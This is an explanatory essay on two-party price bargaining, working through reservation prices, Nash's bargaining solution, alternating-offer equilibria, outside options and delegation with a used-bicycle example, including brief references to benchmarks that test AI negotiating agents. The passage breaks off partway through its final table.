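# Reservation prices, walk-away points and monotonic concession in two-party price bargaining

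## The basic terms of bargaining over a price

Price bargaining is negotiation between a buyer and a seller over a single number, the price at which a good changes hands. It is simpler than related negotiations, such as those over wages, procurement contracts and trade between states. Whatever the buyer saves, the seller loses, but if some price suits both, each does better with a deal than without one. Economists have had a mathematical theory of price bargaining since the 1950s. Computer scientists borrowed it for programs that negotiate with one another, and researchers now use price haggling to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

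### Limits, gains and the surplus

Suppose the seller of a used bicycle will take no less than 60 and the buyer will pay no more than 100. Each figure is a reservation price, the price at which a party is indifferent between the deal and no deal. It usually depends on what the party could get elsewhere, but for now we take both numbers as given.

If the two agree on a price p, the buyer gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 60. At a price of 75, the buyer gains 25 and the seller gains 15. If they never agree, each gains zero, and this pair of zeros is called the disagreement outcome. Gains are measured from where each party started, so zero means that the seller still has the bicycle and the buyer still has the money. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test in which language models haggle with a simulated buyer or seller, uses the same formulas and also gives both sides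 zero when talks fail.

The two gains add up to (100 − p) + (p − 60) = 40, whatever price p the parties agree on. This total is the surplus, and it equals the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's. The price only determines how the parties divide it. A party's surplus share is its gain divided by the surplus, so at a price of 75 the buyer's share is 25/40, or 62.5 percent.

The prices from 60 to 100 form the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). At any price outside it, one party would be better off without a deal. A party that never agrees to a price worse than its own reservation price satisfies individual rationality. This requirement is weak, because the buyer satisfies it whether the price is 61 or 99.

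If the limits are swapped, so that the seller needs at least 100 and the buyer can pay at most 60, the ZOPA is empty, the surplus is −40, and every price leaves at least one party with a loss. The right result is no agreement, and such a negotiation is called a no-deal case. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a teaching sheet from MIT, describes the distance between the two limits as a bargaining range that can be positive or negative, and adds that a negative range rules out a settlement unless somebody's limit changes. In practice, people do revise their limits during talks, but most of the formal theory holds them fixed.

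### Nash's bargaining problem

Individual rationality leaves every price from 60 to 100 open. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, trace the formal attempt to narrow this range to the mathematician John Nash's work in the early 1950s. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, leaves out the haggling and asks what two bargainers should expect to get if they are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences.

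A bargaining problem in this sense consists of the set of all pairs of utilities that the two people could reach together and the pair they get if they do not cooperate, which Nash sets at zero for both. A utility is a number that measures how much a person wants an outcome, including a gamble. The set of reachable pairs must be bounded and must contain every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Nash justifies the second condition by noting that the parties can always agree to let chance decide between two deals. For the bicycle, the set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (40, 0) and (0, 40). The possible prices give the points on its long side, and lotteries between a deal and no deal give the rest.

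A solution is a rule that picks one point from every such set. Nash wants the rule to have four properties, which later writers call his axioms. Efficiency requires that the rule never pick a point when another available point is better for both parties. Symmetry requires that the rule give the parties equal utilities whenever swapping them leaves the set unchanged. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if the rule picks a deal from a set, it still picks that deal after other deals are removed. Scale invariance requires that the units used to measure each person's utility not affect which deal the rule picks. Nash does not list scale invariance among his assumptions, because he builds it into his notion of utility.

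Independence is the least obvious of the four, and Nash defends it separately. If two rational people would agree on a certain deal when every deal is available, they should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue some of the others, and the promise should not change the deal they reach.

The only rule with all four properties is to choose the point at which the product of the two gains is largest. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that this point is at (1, 1). No point in the set can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line where utilities sum to 2. In that square, (1, 1) is the only point that satisfies both efficiency and symmetry, so the rule must choose it. The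 original set lies within the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence the rule must choose the same point there.

For the bicycle, the product of gains is (100 − p)(p − 60), which equals 400 − (p − 80)². It is largest at a price of 80, where the squared term is zero.

| Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's surplus share | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
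| 70 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 300 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 400 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 300 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 0% | 0 |

So the Nash solution splits the surplus evenly. In a case this simple, there is no need to maximize the product, since the triangle is symmetric and the symmetry and efficiency axioms alone give 20 each. The other two axioms are needed when the set is asymmetric. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a whip, a pen, a knife and other small goods without any money. The solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, in units that can't be compared between them. If those units were money and the two could also pay each other, they would do slightly better if Bill kept a ball that he values more than Jack does. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and a cash payment would give each of them 9. Nash shows that, in general, both bargainers make the same money profit in such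 cases.

The even split depends on treating a unit of money as equally valuable at every level of gain. If the buyer's utility is instead the square root of the buyer's gain, a standard way to describe a risk-averse person, the product √(100 − p) × (p − 60) is largest at a price of about 86.67, and the buyer keeps only a third of the surplus. If the seller is equally risk-averse, the price returns to 80.

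Maximising the product mechanically can also lead to a deal that hurts both sides. In the no-deal case, with the limits swapped, a price of 80 leaves each party 20 worse off, yet the product of the two losses is again 400. Nash avoids this by considering only situations in which both people could gain, so a program that uses the product must first check for individual rationality, meaning that neither party does worse than with no deal.

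### Three protocols

Nash's solution gives a price but doesn't explain how the parties reach it. Explaining that requires rules for the bargaining. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, a University of Amsterdam lecture on negotiating software, separates the protocol from the strategy. The protocol is the public set of rules that determines which moves are legal, when the talks end and what the parties have then agreed. A strategy is a party's private plan for using those rules to its own advantage.

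In the shortest protocol, both sides make a single offer at the same time, with no second round. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a version in which buyer and seller each submit a sealed offer, and the two offers determine whether a sale takes place and at what price. Under the rule studied in *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), a sale takes place if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and the price is halfway between them. A bid of 90 against an ask of 70 gives a sale at 80. A bid of 75 against an ask of 85 gives no sale, and the pair lose the surplus of 40 that a sale would have produced.

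Alternating offers come closer to what people do in a shop. One party names a price, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer, or ends the talks. The seller might ask 95, the buyer offer 65, the seller come down to 88, the buyer go up to 74, and the seller ask 82, which the buyer accepts. The buyer gains 18 and the seller 22. Each new offer in this exchange is a concession, because it is better for the other party than the previous offer from the same party. Concession is monotonic if a party's offers never move back in its own favour. Some protocols enforce this, while others leave it to the parties. Zhang and colleagues enforce it and also cap the number of rounds.

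Under repeated simultaneous offers, both parties name a price at the same time in each round. In the form that Endriss presents, each party may open with any price and must then either concede or repeat its last offer in each later round. The talks succeed as soon as one party proposes something at least as good for the other as the other's own proposal. With prices, this means that the buyer's bid has reached or passed the seller's ask. For example, the bids might be 65, 72, 79 and 82 while the asks are 95, 88, 83 and 79. In the fourth round the offers cross, so each party prefers the other's proposal to its own, and a coin toss decides between 82 and 79. The talks fail as soon as neither party concedes in a round. This can happen even when the bid is 79 and the ask is 83, only four apart and both well inside the ZOPA.

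### Information, delay and equilibrium

How parties bargain under any of these rules depends on what they know. With complete information, which Nash assumes, each party knows both limits and knows that the other knows them. With private information, each party knows its own limit and has only a rough idea of the other's, which theorists represent as a probability for each possible value. The buyer of the bicycle might think the seller's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 90. Real haggling nearly always involves private information. So do tests of software negotiators, although the evaluator knows both limits and can tell afterwards which deals were possible.

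Endriss points out that a party generally has to know the other's preferences in order to concede, because otherwise it cannot tell which new proposal the other would like better. In a negotiation over price alone, however, a seller can concede without knowing the buyer's limit, because every buyer prefers a lower price.

Delay also reduces the value of a deal. Theorists usually express this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that converts next round's gains into today's. With a factor of 0.9, the buyer's gain of 20 from a price of 80 is worth 18 if the deal comes one round later and 16.2 if it comes two rounds later. A buyer who is sure of getting 80 in the next round should therefore accept any price up to 82 now, because 82 leaves a gain of 18, but should turn down 83, even though it is far below the limit of 100. A factor of 0.9 can represent either impatience or a one-in-ten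 chance, each round, that the talks collapse and leave both parties with zero.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither party could do better by changing its own while the other's stays the same. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, which is a separate idea from Nash's proposal to maximise a product. Suppose both parties make a single simultaneous offer with complete information. If both name 80, neither wants to change: a seller who asks more loses the sale, and one who asks less lowers the price. The same is true if both name 65, 95 or any other price in the ZOPA. A bid of 50 and an ask of 110 are also an equilibrium, because neither party can bring about a sale alone except at a loss. In that case there is no sale, and both parties miss out on the surplus.

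Equilibrium alone may therefore predict very little. When talks run over several rounds, theorists narrow the possible outcomes by requiring each strategy to be the best available at every point the talks could reach. This rules out threats that a party would not want to carry out. With alternating offers, complete information and discounting, the requirement leaves a single price. When limits are private, a strategy must assign an offer to each limit the party might have. Chatterjee and Samuelson found that in equilibrium a party's offer rises with its reservation price and depends on its guess about the other party's.

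### The limit, the exit and the path of offers

A buyer's reservation price is the most they would pay, and their walk-away point is the price or moment at which they end the talks. Both are separate from the series of offers they make, although everyday talk confuses the three. Rowe does too, defining the reservation point both as the point beyond which a party will not go and as the point at which its best alternative becomes preferable to "starting or continuing" the negotiation. That is good advice for a student preparing to buy a house, but it uses one term for both what a deal is worth to a party and how that party behaves. Two buyers might each be willing to pay up to 100 for the bicycle. One opens at 50, goes up by ten each round and stays until the shop closes. The other opens at 70, hardly moves, and leaves if the seller is still asking more than 85 after four rounds. They have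 the same reservation price but different walk-away points, and the seller sees different offers from each. Zhang and colleagues keep these things separate in their simulated counterparts by drawing the reservation price first and then using separate parts of the program to control opening offers, counter-offers, acceptance and leaving. A seller who watches the second buyer walk out at 90 has learned something about that buyer's patience, but would be wrong to conclude that the bicycle was worth less than 90 to them.

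## The reservation price and where it comes from

So far the limits of 60 and 100 have come from nowhere. A party is indifferent at its reservation price R, so it can work out R by setting two utilities equal:

u(deal at price R) = u(no deal).

"No deal" stands for whatever the party would do next. Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, gives the general rule that the least acceptable agreement should be worth at least as much, on average, as what the party would do after a "no". The party might buy elsewhere, go to court, wait for somebody else to turn up, or keep haggling with the same person. Raiffa, in *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, the online companion to a 2003 textbook, likewise has the negotiator explore the best alternative first and only then settle on a number, which Raiffa calls the reservation value.

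When the deal and the best alternative can both be valued in money, the reservation price R can be calculated. Let V be what the bicycle is worth to the buyer and G the gain the buyer would make from the best alternative. Buying at R leaves the buyer a gain of V − R, which must equal G, so R = V − G. For the seller, R is the amount the best alternative would bring in after costs.

### A certain alternative

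Suppose the bicycle is worth 140 to the buyer. A shop across town sells a slightly worse one, worth 135 to the buyer, for 85 plus 10 for delivery. Buying from the shop would leave the buyer a gain of 135 − 95 = 40, so the buyer's reservation price is 140 − 40 = 100. Adding the 10 for delivery and the 5 difference in quality to the shop's price of 85 gives the same figure. A dealer has offered the seller 68, but getting the bicycle there costs 8, so the seller's reservation price is 60.

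Switching costs raise the buyer's limit and lower the seller's. If delivery and the trip to the dealer were free, the buyer's limit would be 90 and the seller's 68, and the surplus would shrink by nearly half, from 40 to 22.

The legal scholar Russell Korobkin works through a larger purchase in a 2000 article, excerpted in *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010). Esau wants to buy Jacob's catering business and could buy another for $190,000. If the two businesses are identical, Esau's limit is $190,000. If Jacob's is worth $10,000 more to him, his limit is $200,000, and if it is worth $10,000 less, his limit is $180,000.

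### A risky alternative

Often nobody knows what the alternative will bring. Suppose the seller's only other choice is a stall at a weekend market, where the bicycle will fetch either 100 or 30, with equal chances. The average is 65. A seller who dislikes risk will take less than that for certain, and the sum that is exactly as good as the gamble is called its certainty equivalent. With the square root of money as the utility, the equation is

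√R = ½√100 + ½√30 ≈ 7.74,

which gives a limit of about 60. The seller gives up 5 on average to avoid the gamble.

In Korobkin's example, Goliath is suing David and has a 75 percent chance of winning $100,000, so a trial is worth $75,000 on average. If Goliath's utility is the square root of the money he receives, risk aversion alone would reduce that value to $56,250. Korobkin supposes that Goliath would settle for $50,000 once lawyers' fees and emotional strain are also counted. A plaintiff who values public vindication at an extra $10,000 might instead hold out for $85,000. Risk and legal costs raise the most that David would pay to settle. When both sides dread a trial, there is therefore room for a deal even if they agree on the odds. Korobkin adds that litigants tend to interpret the evidence in their own favour, which narrows that room.

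### Continued search

A seller with no rival offer in hand can still wait for one. Suppose each new visitor costs the seller 10, in advertising and a lost afternoon, and makes a single offer that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 100. Let R be the value of continuing to search. The seller pays 10, sees an offer x, and then takes the better of x and further searching:

R = −10 + E[max(x, R)],

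where E stands for the average over all possible offers. Since max(x, R) is R plus any amount by which x exceeds it, R cancels from both sides, leaving

10 = E[max(x − R, 0)].

At the seller's limit, R, the cost of one more search equals the expected improvement in the offer. At R = 60, half of all visitors offer more than 60, and their offers exceed it by 20 on average, so the expected improvement is 10. This equals the cost of one visitor, so the seller's limit is again 60. As a check, a seller who follows this rule sees two visitors on average, spends 20, and sells for 80 on average, which nets 60. If a visitor cost only 2.5, the limit would be 80.

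Economists developed this rule for job seekers. A job pays in every period, so the formula has an extra factor. In the version that Acemoglu (2024), in *Search, Matching, Unemployment*, derives, the reservation wage R satisfies

R − b = β/(1 − β) × E[max(w − R, 0)],

where b is income while unemployed, w is a wage offer and β is the discount factor. The left side is what a worker forgoes by turning down a wage of R for one period. With β at 0.9, the factor on the right is 9, because a better wage keeps paying. Border, in *Notes on Simple Job Search Models*, draws the two sides as curves, one rising and one falling, which cross at the reservation wage. Greater patience lifts the falling curve and moves the crossing point up, so a patient worker holds out for more.

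In both versions the limit stays the same however long the search has lasted, because the prospects from searching again are always the same. A deadline makes the limit change over time. If the bicycle seller is about to move abroad and an unsold bicycle would be worth nothing, the limit is 55.6 with two more visitors to come and 50 with one.

### Terms close to the reservation price

Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced the phrase "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA, in *Getting to Yes* (1981). A BATNA is a course of action, and a reservation price is a number that depends on it. For the bicycle buyer, the BATNA is going to the shop. A buyer who takes the shop's price of 85 as the limit will turn down an offer of 90 and end up 10 worse off. Sebenius notes that the original wording seems to exclude other negotiated deals, though the best alternative to a deal with one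 party is often a deal with another. He also objects to the common complaint of having "no BATNA", because something always follows a refusal, even if it is as bad as jail.

A target is what a party hopes to get. In a passage included by Folberg and colleagues, the negotiation teacher Richard Shell argues that people who concentrate on their bottom line tend to settle just above it, while those with ambitious but believable goals do better. Korobkin's later work suggests that high aspirations also lead to more failed talks and more disappointment. An opening offer, by contrast, is chosen for its effect on the other side. Our buyer might have a limit of 100, a target of 75 and an opening offer of 65.

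Willingness to pay, a term from market research and consumer economics, often means the most a person would pay for a good rather than go without it, which is 140 for the bicycle. Willingness to pay equals the reservation price only when the buyer has no better alternative than going without.

A seller should usually set an auction reserve, the lowest bid they will accept, above their reservation price. Suppose a seller's reservation price for a bicycle is 60, and the only bidder's is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. A reserve of r earns the seller r − 60 if the bidder meets it, which happens with probability (100 − r)/100. The expected gain is therefore (r − 60)(100 − r)/100, which is largest at r = 80. With that reserve, the seller loses some profitable sales, such as to a bidder who would have paid 70, but gets a higher price from a bidder willing to pay at least 80.

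### Limits that change during the talks

The indifference equation gives a party's limit at a particular moment, and the limit changes when the party's alternatives change. When Esau looks harder and finds a business like Jacob's for $175,000, his limit drops to $175,000 at once. Sebenius gives the case of someone who wins a new car while haggling with a dealer over a replacement for an old one. If a friend offers our buyer a bicycle that would leave a gain of 60, the buyer's limit falls from 100 to 80, and a price of 85, which was acceptable before, is now worse than the friend's offer. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that bargain for a user. In 30 percent of its situations, the user tightens the limit at the third turn, and a deal that meets only the old limit counts as a breach.

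A new alternative changes a reservation price from outside the talks. The concept is harder to apply when the other side knows more about what the good is worth, because that side's offers are then evidence of the good's value and can themselves change the reservation price. A seller who drops from 95 to 50 without being pressed may know about a crack in the frame, so a buyer who was ready to pay 100 might now refuse 50.

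*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a good that is worth either 1 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probability. Software agents for the seller and the buyer each receive a private signal, high or low, which in one example is right 78 percent of the time for the seller and 72 percent for the buyer. The buyer has no valuable alternative, so the buyer's reservation price equals the good's expected value. After the buyer's agent receives a low signal, that is 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 3 = 1.56. If the agent then learns the seller's signal, the reservation price rises to 2.16 if that signal was high and falls to 1.20 if it was low.

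The price itself can reveal this information if sellers with high and low signals charge different prices. If they all charge the same, the buyer learns nothing and stays at 1.56. A seller with a low signal would like to pass for one with a high signal, so a high price is convincing only if a low-signal seller would lose too many sales by charging it. The buyer still has a point of indifference, but it depends on what each possible offer would imply, so it can only be written down beforehand as a rule, not as one number. Raiffa treats a related problem in auctions for a prize of uncertain value, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the value most and often loses money.

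### Limits handed to a delegate

People often give a delegate a price limit without explaining it. A delegate told to pay "no more than 100" doesn't know that the limit is based on the price at a shop across town, and will keep using it after the shop has closed. Instructions can include the reason. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) does this by telling each AI bargainer in its prompt that it can always trade in the market at its limit if the talks fail.

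In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argues that a bargainer can gain from being unable to retreat, for example by sending a delegate who can't adjust. At any price between the two limits, at least one party would retreat if pressed, and both parties know it. A party can avoid being pressed further by making its own retreat impossible. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, so the buyer is better off walking away. The bet changes one side of the buyer's indifference equation and so lowers the reservation price to $16,000. A seller who understands this, and whose own limit is below $16,000, does best to accept $16,000.

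A delegate can commit the buyer just as the bet does. In Schelling's example, a board authorises its agent to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for months, so the seller has nobody to argue with. This works only if the seller can see the mandate and believes it is fixed. Otherwise the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. It also fails if the seller has already made a similar commitment to $19,000, or can pay off whoever can release the buyer. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta later built a formal model in which bargainers are committed because backing down would leave them worse off. In that model, bargainers who know each other well agree at once, but there are also equilibria with delay.

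The main danger, according to Schelling, is a fixed position beyond what the other side can concede. We can calculate its size in the bicycle example. Suppose the buyer's true limit is 100, the seller's is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 90, and the delegate may offer only one fixed price. A deal is then always possible in principle. The gains below are averages that count failed talks as zero.

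| Delegate's fixed price | Chance of a deal | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 70 | 60% | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 80 | 80% | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 90 | 100% | 10 | 25 | 35 |

The buyer's best mandate is 70, which earns 18 on average and loses two deals in five. If the parties always reached a deal and split the surplus evenly, each would average 17.5, so the mandate earns the buyer only 0.5 more on average and costs the seller 8.5. The buyer gains much more from a mandate when it knows the seller's limit. Against a seller known to accept no less than 60, a mandate of 61 would earn the buyer 39 of the 40 units of surplus.

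Classroom results suggest that tight limits help even when the other side can't see them. Kellogg's *DECS 452 Week 6*, a set of business-school notes, gives average prices from an exercise run between 1987 and 2016, in which sellers had a private limit of $1,900 or $2,900 and buyers one of $4,100 or $5,100. Buyers with the $4,100 limit paid on average $138 less than those with the $5,100 limit when the seller's limit was $1,900, and $221 less when it was $2,900. An even split of the surplus would have made the difference $500. More than 97 percent of pairs reached a deal under every combination of limits. But the two sides' limits were always at least $1,200 apart, so the exercise shows the benefit of a tight limit only where it was unlikely to prevent a deal.

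Delegates also have interests of their own. Schelling notes that some agents' rewards depend more on reaching a deal than on its terms, and such an agent will be quick to use any discretion the mandate allows. Cai and Cont's *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* studies a seller whose contract with an intermediary has to both motivate the intermediary and impress the buyer. In Kosterina's *Delegated Bargaining* (2021), the agent knows the cost of agreement, but the person who sends the agent does not. Using an agent can still help, but some of the equilibria involve wasteful delay.

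In Xie's model, a deal can also fail when neither side is greedy. Suppose the seller instructs a pricing agent to leave the buyer a fifth of the good's value, and the buyer instructs a buying agent to insist on a fifth. If the pricing agent estimates the value at 110, it asks 88, and if the buying agent estimates it at 100, it accepts no more than 80. The talks fail, although the seller would have taken 60 and the buyer, with no alternative, would have gained from any price below 100. In general, when both sides use the same share, a sale requires the seller's estimate to be no higher than the buyer's. Because the disagreement is about value, proof that the pricing agent followed its instructions doesn't help, but evidence of what it knows might, since that can raise the buyer's estimate.

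Schelling's buyer restricts a delegate to get a better price, whereas Xie's buyer does so out of distrust and misses some good deals as a result. In one numerical example, the buyer demands 25 percent of the estimated value when the seller's pricing rule is hidden, but only 5 percent when the seller can prove that the rule is restrained. The seller's payoff rises from about 0.85 to 1.10, before subtracting the cost of the proof. Xie chose the parameters to show that such a case can exist and has no market data, so how often real buyers would loosen their mandates this way is an open question.

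## Walking away and the value of outside options

A party's reservation price determines which deals it should refuse, but not what price the two sides will settle on or when one of them should leave. Both depend on what a party can expect after refusing an offer. The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out the basic case in 1982.

### Rubinstein's alternating-offers game

In Rubinstein's game, a buyer and a seller with complete information take turns making offers, and there is no last round. Suppose the bicycle is worth 100 to the buyer and 60 to the seller, neither can trade elsewhere, both have a discount factor of 0.9, and the seller makes the first offer.

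The game looks the same every time the seller's turn comes round, so we can look for an equilibrium in which the seller always asks one price, S, and the buyer always offers another, B. The seller should ask the highest price the buyer will accept. At that price the buyer is indifferent between paying S now and paying B one round later:

100 − S = 0.9 × (100 − B).

The buyer should likewise offer the lowest price the seller will accept:

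B − 60 = 0.9 × (S − 60).

If the seller's gain is g, then S = 60 + g. The second equation gives B = 60 + 0.9g, which leaves the buyer 40 − 0.9g. The first equation then becomes 40 − g = 36 − 0.81g, so g is 4/0.19, or about 21.05. The seller asks 81.05 and the buyer accepts at once. If the buyer had gone first, the price would have been 78.95.

Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a University of Toronto lecture, checks that neither party gains by departing from this plan. If the seller opens at 85, for example, the buyer refuses and offers 78.95, which the seller accepts. The seller's gain of 18.95 comes one round later, so it is worth only 17.05 now, less than the 21.05 available under the plan.

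The two equations yield an equilibrium but do not rule out others. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that no others exist. In our example, a buyer can never gain more than 40, so refusing today is worth at most 36, and the buyer must accept any price that leaves more than that. The seller can therefore count on gaining at least 4 when proposing. A seller who can count on 4 next round will refuse anything worth less than 3.6 now, so a buyer who is proposing can gain at most 36.4. This raises the seller's guaranteed gain to 40 − 0.9 × 36.4 = 7.24. Repeating the argument raises it to 9.86, then 11.99, and eventually to 21.05. The same argument applied to the seller's maximum gain lowers it from 40 to 36.4, then 33.48, and eventually also to 21.05.

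In this equilibrium nobody makes a concession. The counteroffers affect the price only because both parties can work out what would follow a refusal.

Patience has a large effect on the price. If the parties have different discount factors, a seller who makes the first offer gets a share (1 − δ_b)/(1 − δ_s δ_b) of the surplus, where δ_b is the buyer's factor and δ_s the seller's. If the buyer's factor drops to 0.8 while the seller's stays at 0.9, the price rises to 88.57. If both factors approach 1, the price approaches 80, the Nash solution.

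The results are more extreme if each round of delay costs a party a fixed sum instead of a fraction of its gain. According to Binmore and colleagues, a seller who goes first and has the lower cost then takes the whole surplus. The price is 100 if each round costs the seller 1 and the buyer 2, and 61 if those costs are reversed. The prediction also depends on the parties being able to name any price. If prices must be whole numbers and both discount factors are above 0.975, every whole price from 60 to 100 is an equilibrium outcome, because the smallest possible improvement in an offer is then worth more than a party loses by waiting a round.

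### When an outside option changes the price

Now suppose that the buyer, after refusing an offer, can leave and buy an identical bicycle elsewhere for 85. The buyer's reservation price falls from 100 to 85, since the buyer would not pay this seller more than the other price. Splitting the difference between the new limits would give a price of 72.5.

In Rubinstein's game, however, the price stays at 81.05. A buyer who refuses 81.05 can leave and gain 15, or stay and make the next offer, which is worth 18.95 today. Staying is better, so the buyer would never leave and the seller has no reason to lower the price.

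If the other bicycle costs 75, leaving is worth 25 to the buyer, who would walk away from an asking price of 81.05. The seller then does best to ask 75, which makes the buyer exactly as well off as buying the other bicycle would. The seller has no reason to go lower, so the price is 75 rather than the midpoint of 67.5.

This is the outside option principle. Abreu and Manea (2025) explain in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* that an option changes the usual division only when it is binding, and its holder then gets exactly what the option is worth. For our buyer, an alternative matters only if it costs less than 81.05. A dealer's standing offer would help the seller only if it were above 78.95.

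Two parties with limits of 60 and 100 may therefore settle on different prices depending on where the limits came from. Earlier, the buyer's limit was 100 because the bicycle was worth 140 and buying from the shop would have left a gain of 40. If the seller's 60 is what keeping the bicycle is worth, the parties are dividing 80, and without the shop they would settle at 102.11. That would leave the buyer 37.89, less than the shop offers, so the option binds and the price is 100. The seller then captures the entire surplus of 40, whereas a buyer who values the bicycle at only 100 and has no shop to go to pays 81.05.

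### When splitting the difference is right

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare two reasons for reaching agreement: impatience, and the risk that negotiations break down. Suppose neither party minds waiting, but after every refusal there is a 10 percent chance that something ends the talks for good, such as the seller being called away. The buyer would then pay 85 elsewhere, and the seller would keep the bicycle. The buyer's indifference condition gains a term:

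100 − S = 0.9 × (100 − B) + 0.1 × 15.

The seller's condition is unchanged, because the seller still gains nothing if talks break down. Solving the two conditions together gives a price of 73.16. As the risk of breakdown falls towards zero, the price approaches 72.5, halfway between 60 and 85.

| Price elsewhere | Buyer may choose to leave | 10% breakdown risk | Very small breakdown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
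| No alternative | 81.05 | 81.05 | 80 |
| 85 | 81.05 | 73.16 | 72.5 |
| 75 | 75 | 67.89 | 67.5 |

Osborne attributes the difference between the models to how the talks can end. When chance can end them, the buyer may end up with the alternative even if it is worse than continuing, so any improvement in the alternative reduces the loss the buyer risks by refusing an offer. A buyer who decides whether to leave never takes an alternative that is worse than continuing.

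Real negotiations often involve both delay and a risk of breakdown. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a formula for when rounds are very short. The starting point for the split is each party's breakdown gain multiplied by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which talks break down and ρ is the rate at which the party discounts the future. If the two rates are equal, the buyer's starting point is half of its breakdown gain of 15, or 7.5. The parties then split the difference between 60 and 92.5, for a price of 76.25. An option to leave voluntarily still only sets a minimum, so it matters only if it is worth more than the gain from this split.

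The right model therefore depends on how a party would come to use its alternative. A shop that will sell at 85 all week sets a minimum on the buyer's gain, but the buyer shouldn't expect it to bring the price down to 72.5. If the seller may be posted abroad tomorrow, the same shop does improve the buyer's position, because the buyer may have to use it. In wage talks, another job the worker could take is an outside option, while the starting point is what the worker and the firm each receive during a strike. Binmore and colleagues observe that economists commonly use the value of leaving as the starting point in wage models without considering the timing. They acknowledge that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, using a somewhat different model, reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

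The principle is less secure when the value of the alternative depends on another negotiation. Abreu and Manea study a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers, one at a time, with chance deciding who makes each offer. Suppose the first buyer would pay up to 100 and the second up to 90. If all three are very patient, the principle predicts a sale to the first buyer at 90, the most the second would pay, but any price from 80 to 100 is possible in equilibrium. Prices below 90 can arise if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a failed round, because the buyers then hardly compete. Prices above 90 can arise if the first buyer expects that refusing an offer would send the seller into several fruitless rounds with the second. The principle holds if behaviour cannot depend on earlier rounds, or under two weaker conditions that exclude extreme versions of these patterns.

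### Experiments with outside options

*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory: one from the common practice of applying the Nash solution with outside options as the disagreement outcome, and one from the strategic analysis, in which an option is irrelevant unless a bargainer would otherwise leave. The strategic prediction did well. For the bicycle with an alternative at 85, that favours a price of 81.05 over 72.5.

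This result may have more than one explanation. When an option is weak, the outside option principle predicts a nearly even split of the whole surplus, but people may also choose that split because it seems fair. Strong options are a better test, since an even split would then give one party less than walking away would. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), subjects earned their disagreement payoffs, and about a quarter of the time one person's payoff was more than half of the sum to be divided. Subjects still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. However, they received these payoffs only if they failed to agree, and could not choose to take them during the talks.

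Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the discount factor, the outside option, the chance of termination and who moved first in one experiment. The data contradicted most of the game-theoretic predictions, and pairs often failed to obtain all the available gains. People without an outside option asked for more than theory predicted, and opponents with one seemed to expect this. But where theory predicted a larger difference between two conditions, behaviour also tended to differ more. The theory thus seems more useful for predicting which way a change in the rules will move a deal than for predicting the price itself.

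### Leaving as a stopping decision

In the alternating-offers equilibria above, the parties agree at once, so neither uses the option to leave. To explain why people do leave, we need some doubt about whether a deal is possible. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the seller would accept 80, and a 20 percent chance that the seller's limit is above 100, in which case the ZOPA is empty. If a deal is possible, each round has an even chance of producing one at 80, for a gain of 20. Each round also takes time and trouble that the buyer values at 3.

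Let q be the current probability that a ZOPA exists, and w the gain from the outside option. One more round brings a deal with probability q/2, and otherwise the buyer can still leave for w. The buyer should leave when

(q/2) × 20 + (1 − q/2) × w < 3 + w.

The left side is the expected gain from staying one more round, and the right side is the cost of the round plus the outside option. Subtracting w from both sides gives (q/2) × (20 − w) < 3, so the buyer should leave when the expected improvement over the outside option is less than the cost of the round. The buyer only needs to look one round ahead because q falls after every failure, so if the next round isn't worth its cost, no later one will be.

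After one failed round, the probability that a deal is possible but hasn't happened yet is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability that no deal is possible is 0.2. The new q is 0.4/0.6, about 67 percent. The table continues the calculation and compares a buyer who has no alternative with one who can buy an identical bicycle for 90, so that w is 10.

| Failed rounds | Probability of a ZOPA | Expected improvement, no alternative | Expected improvement, alternative at 90 |
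|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
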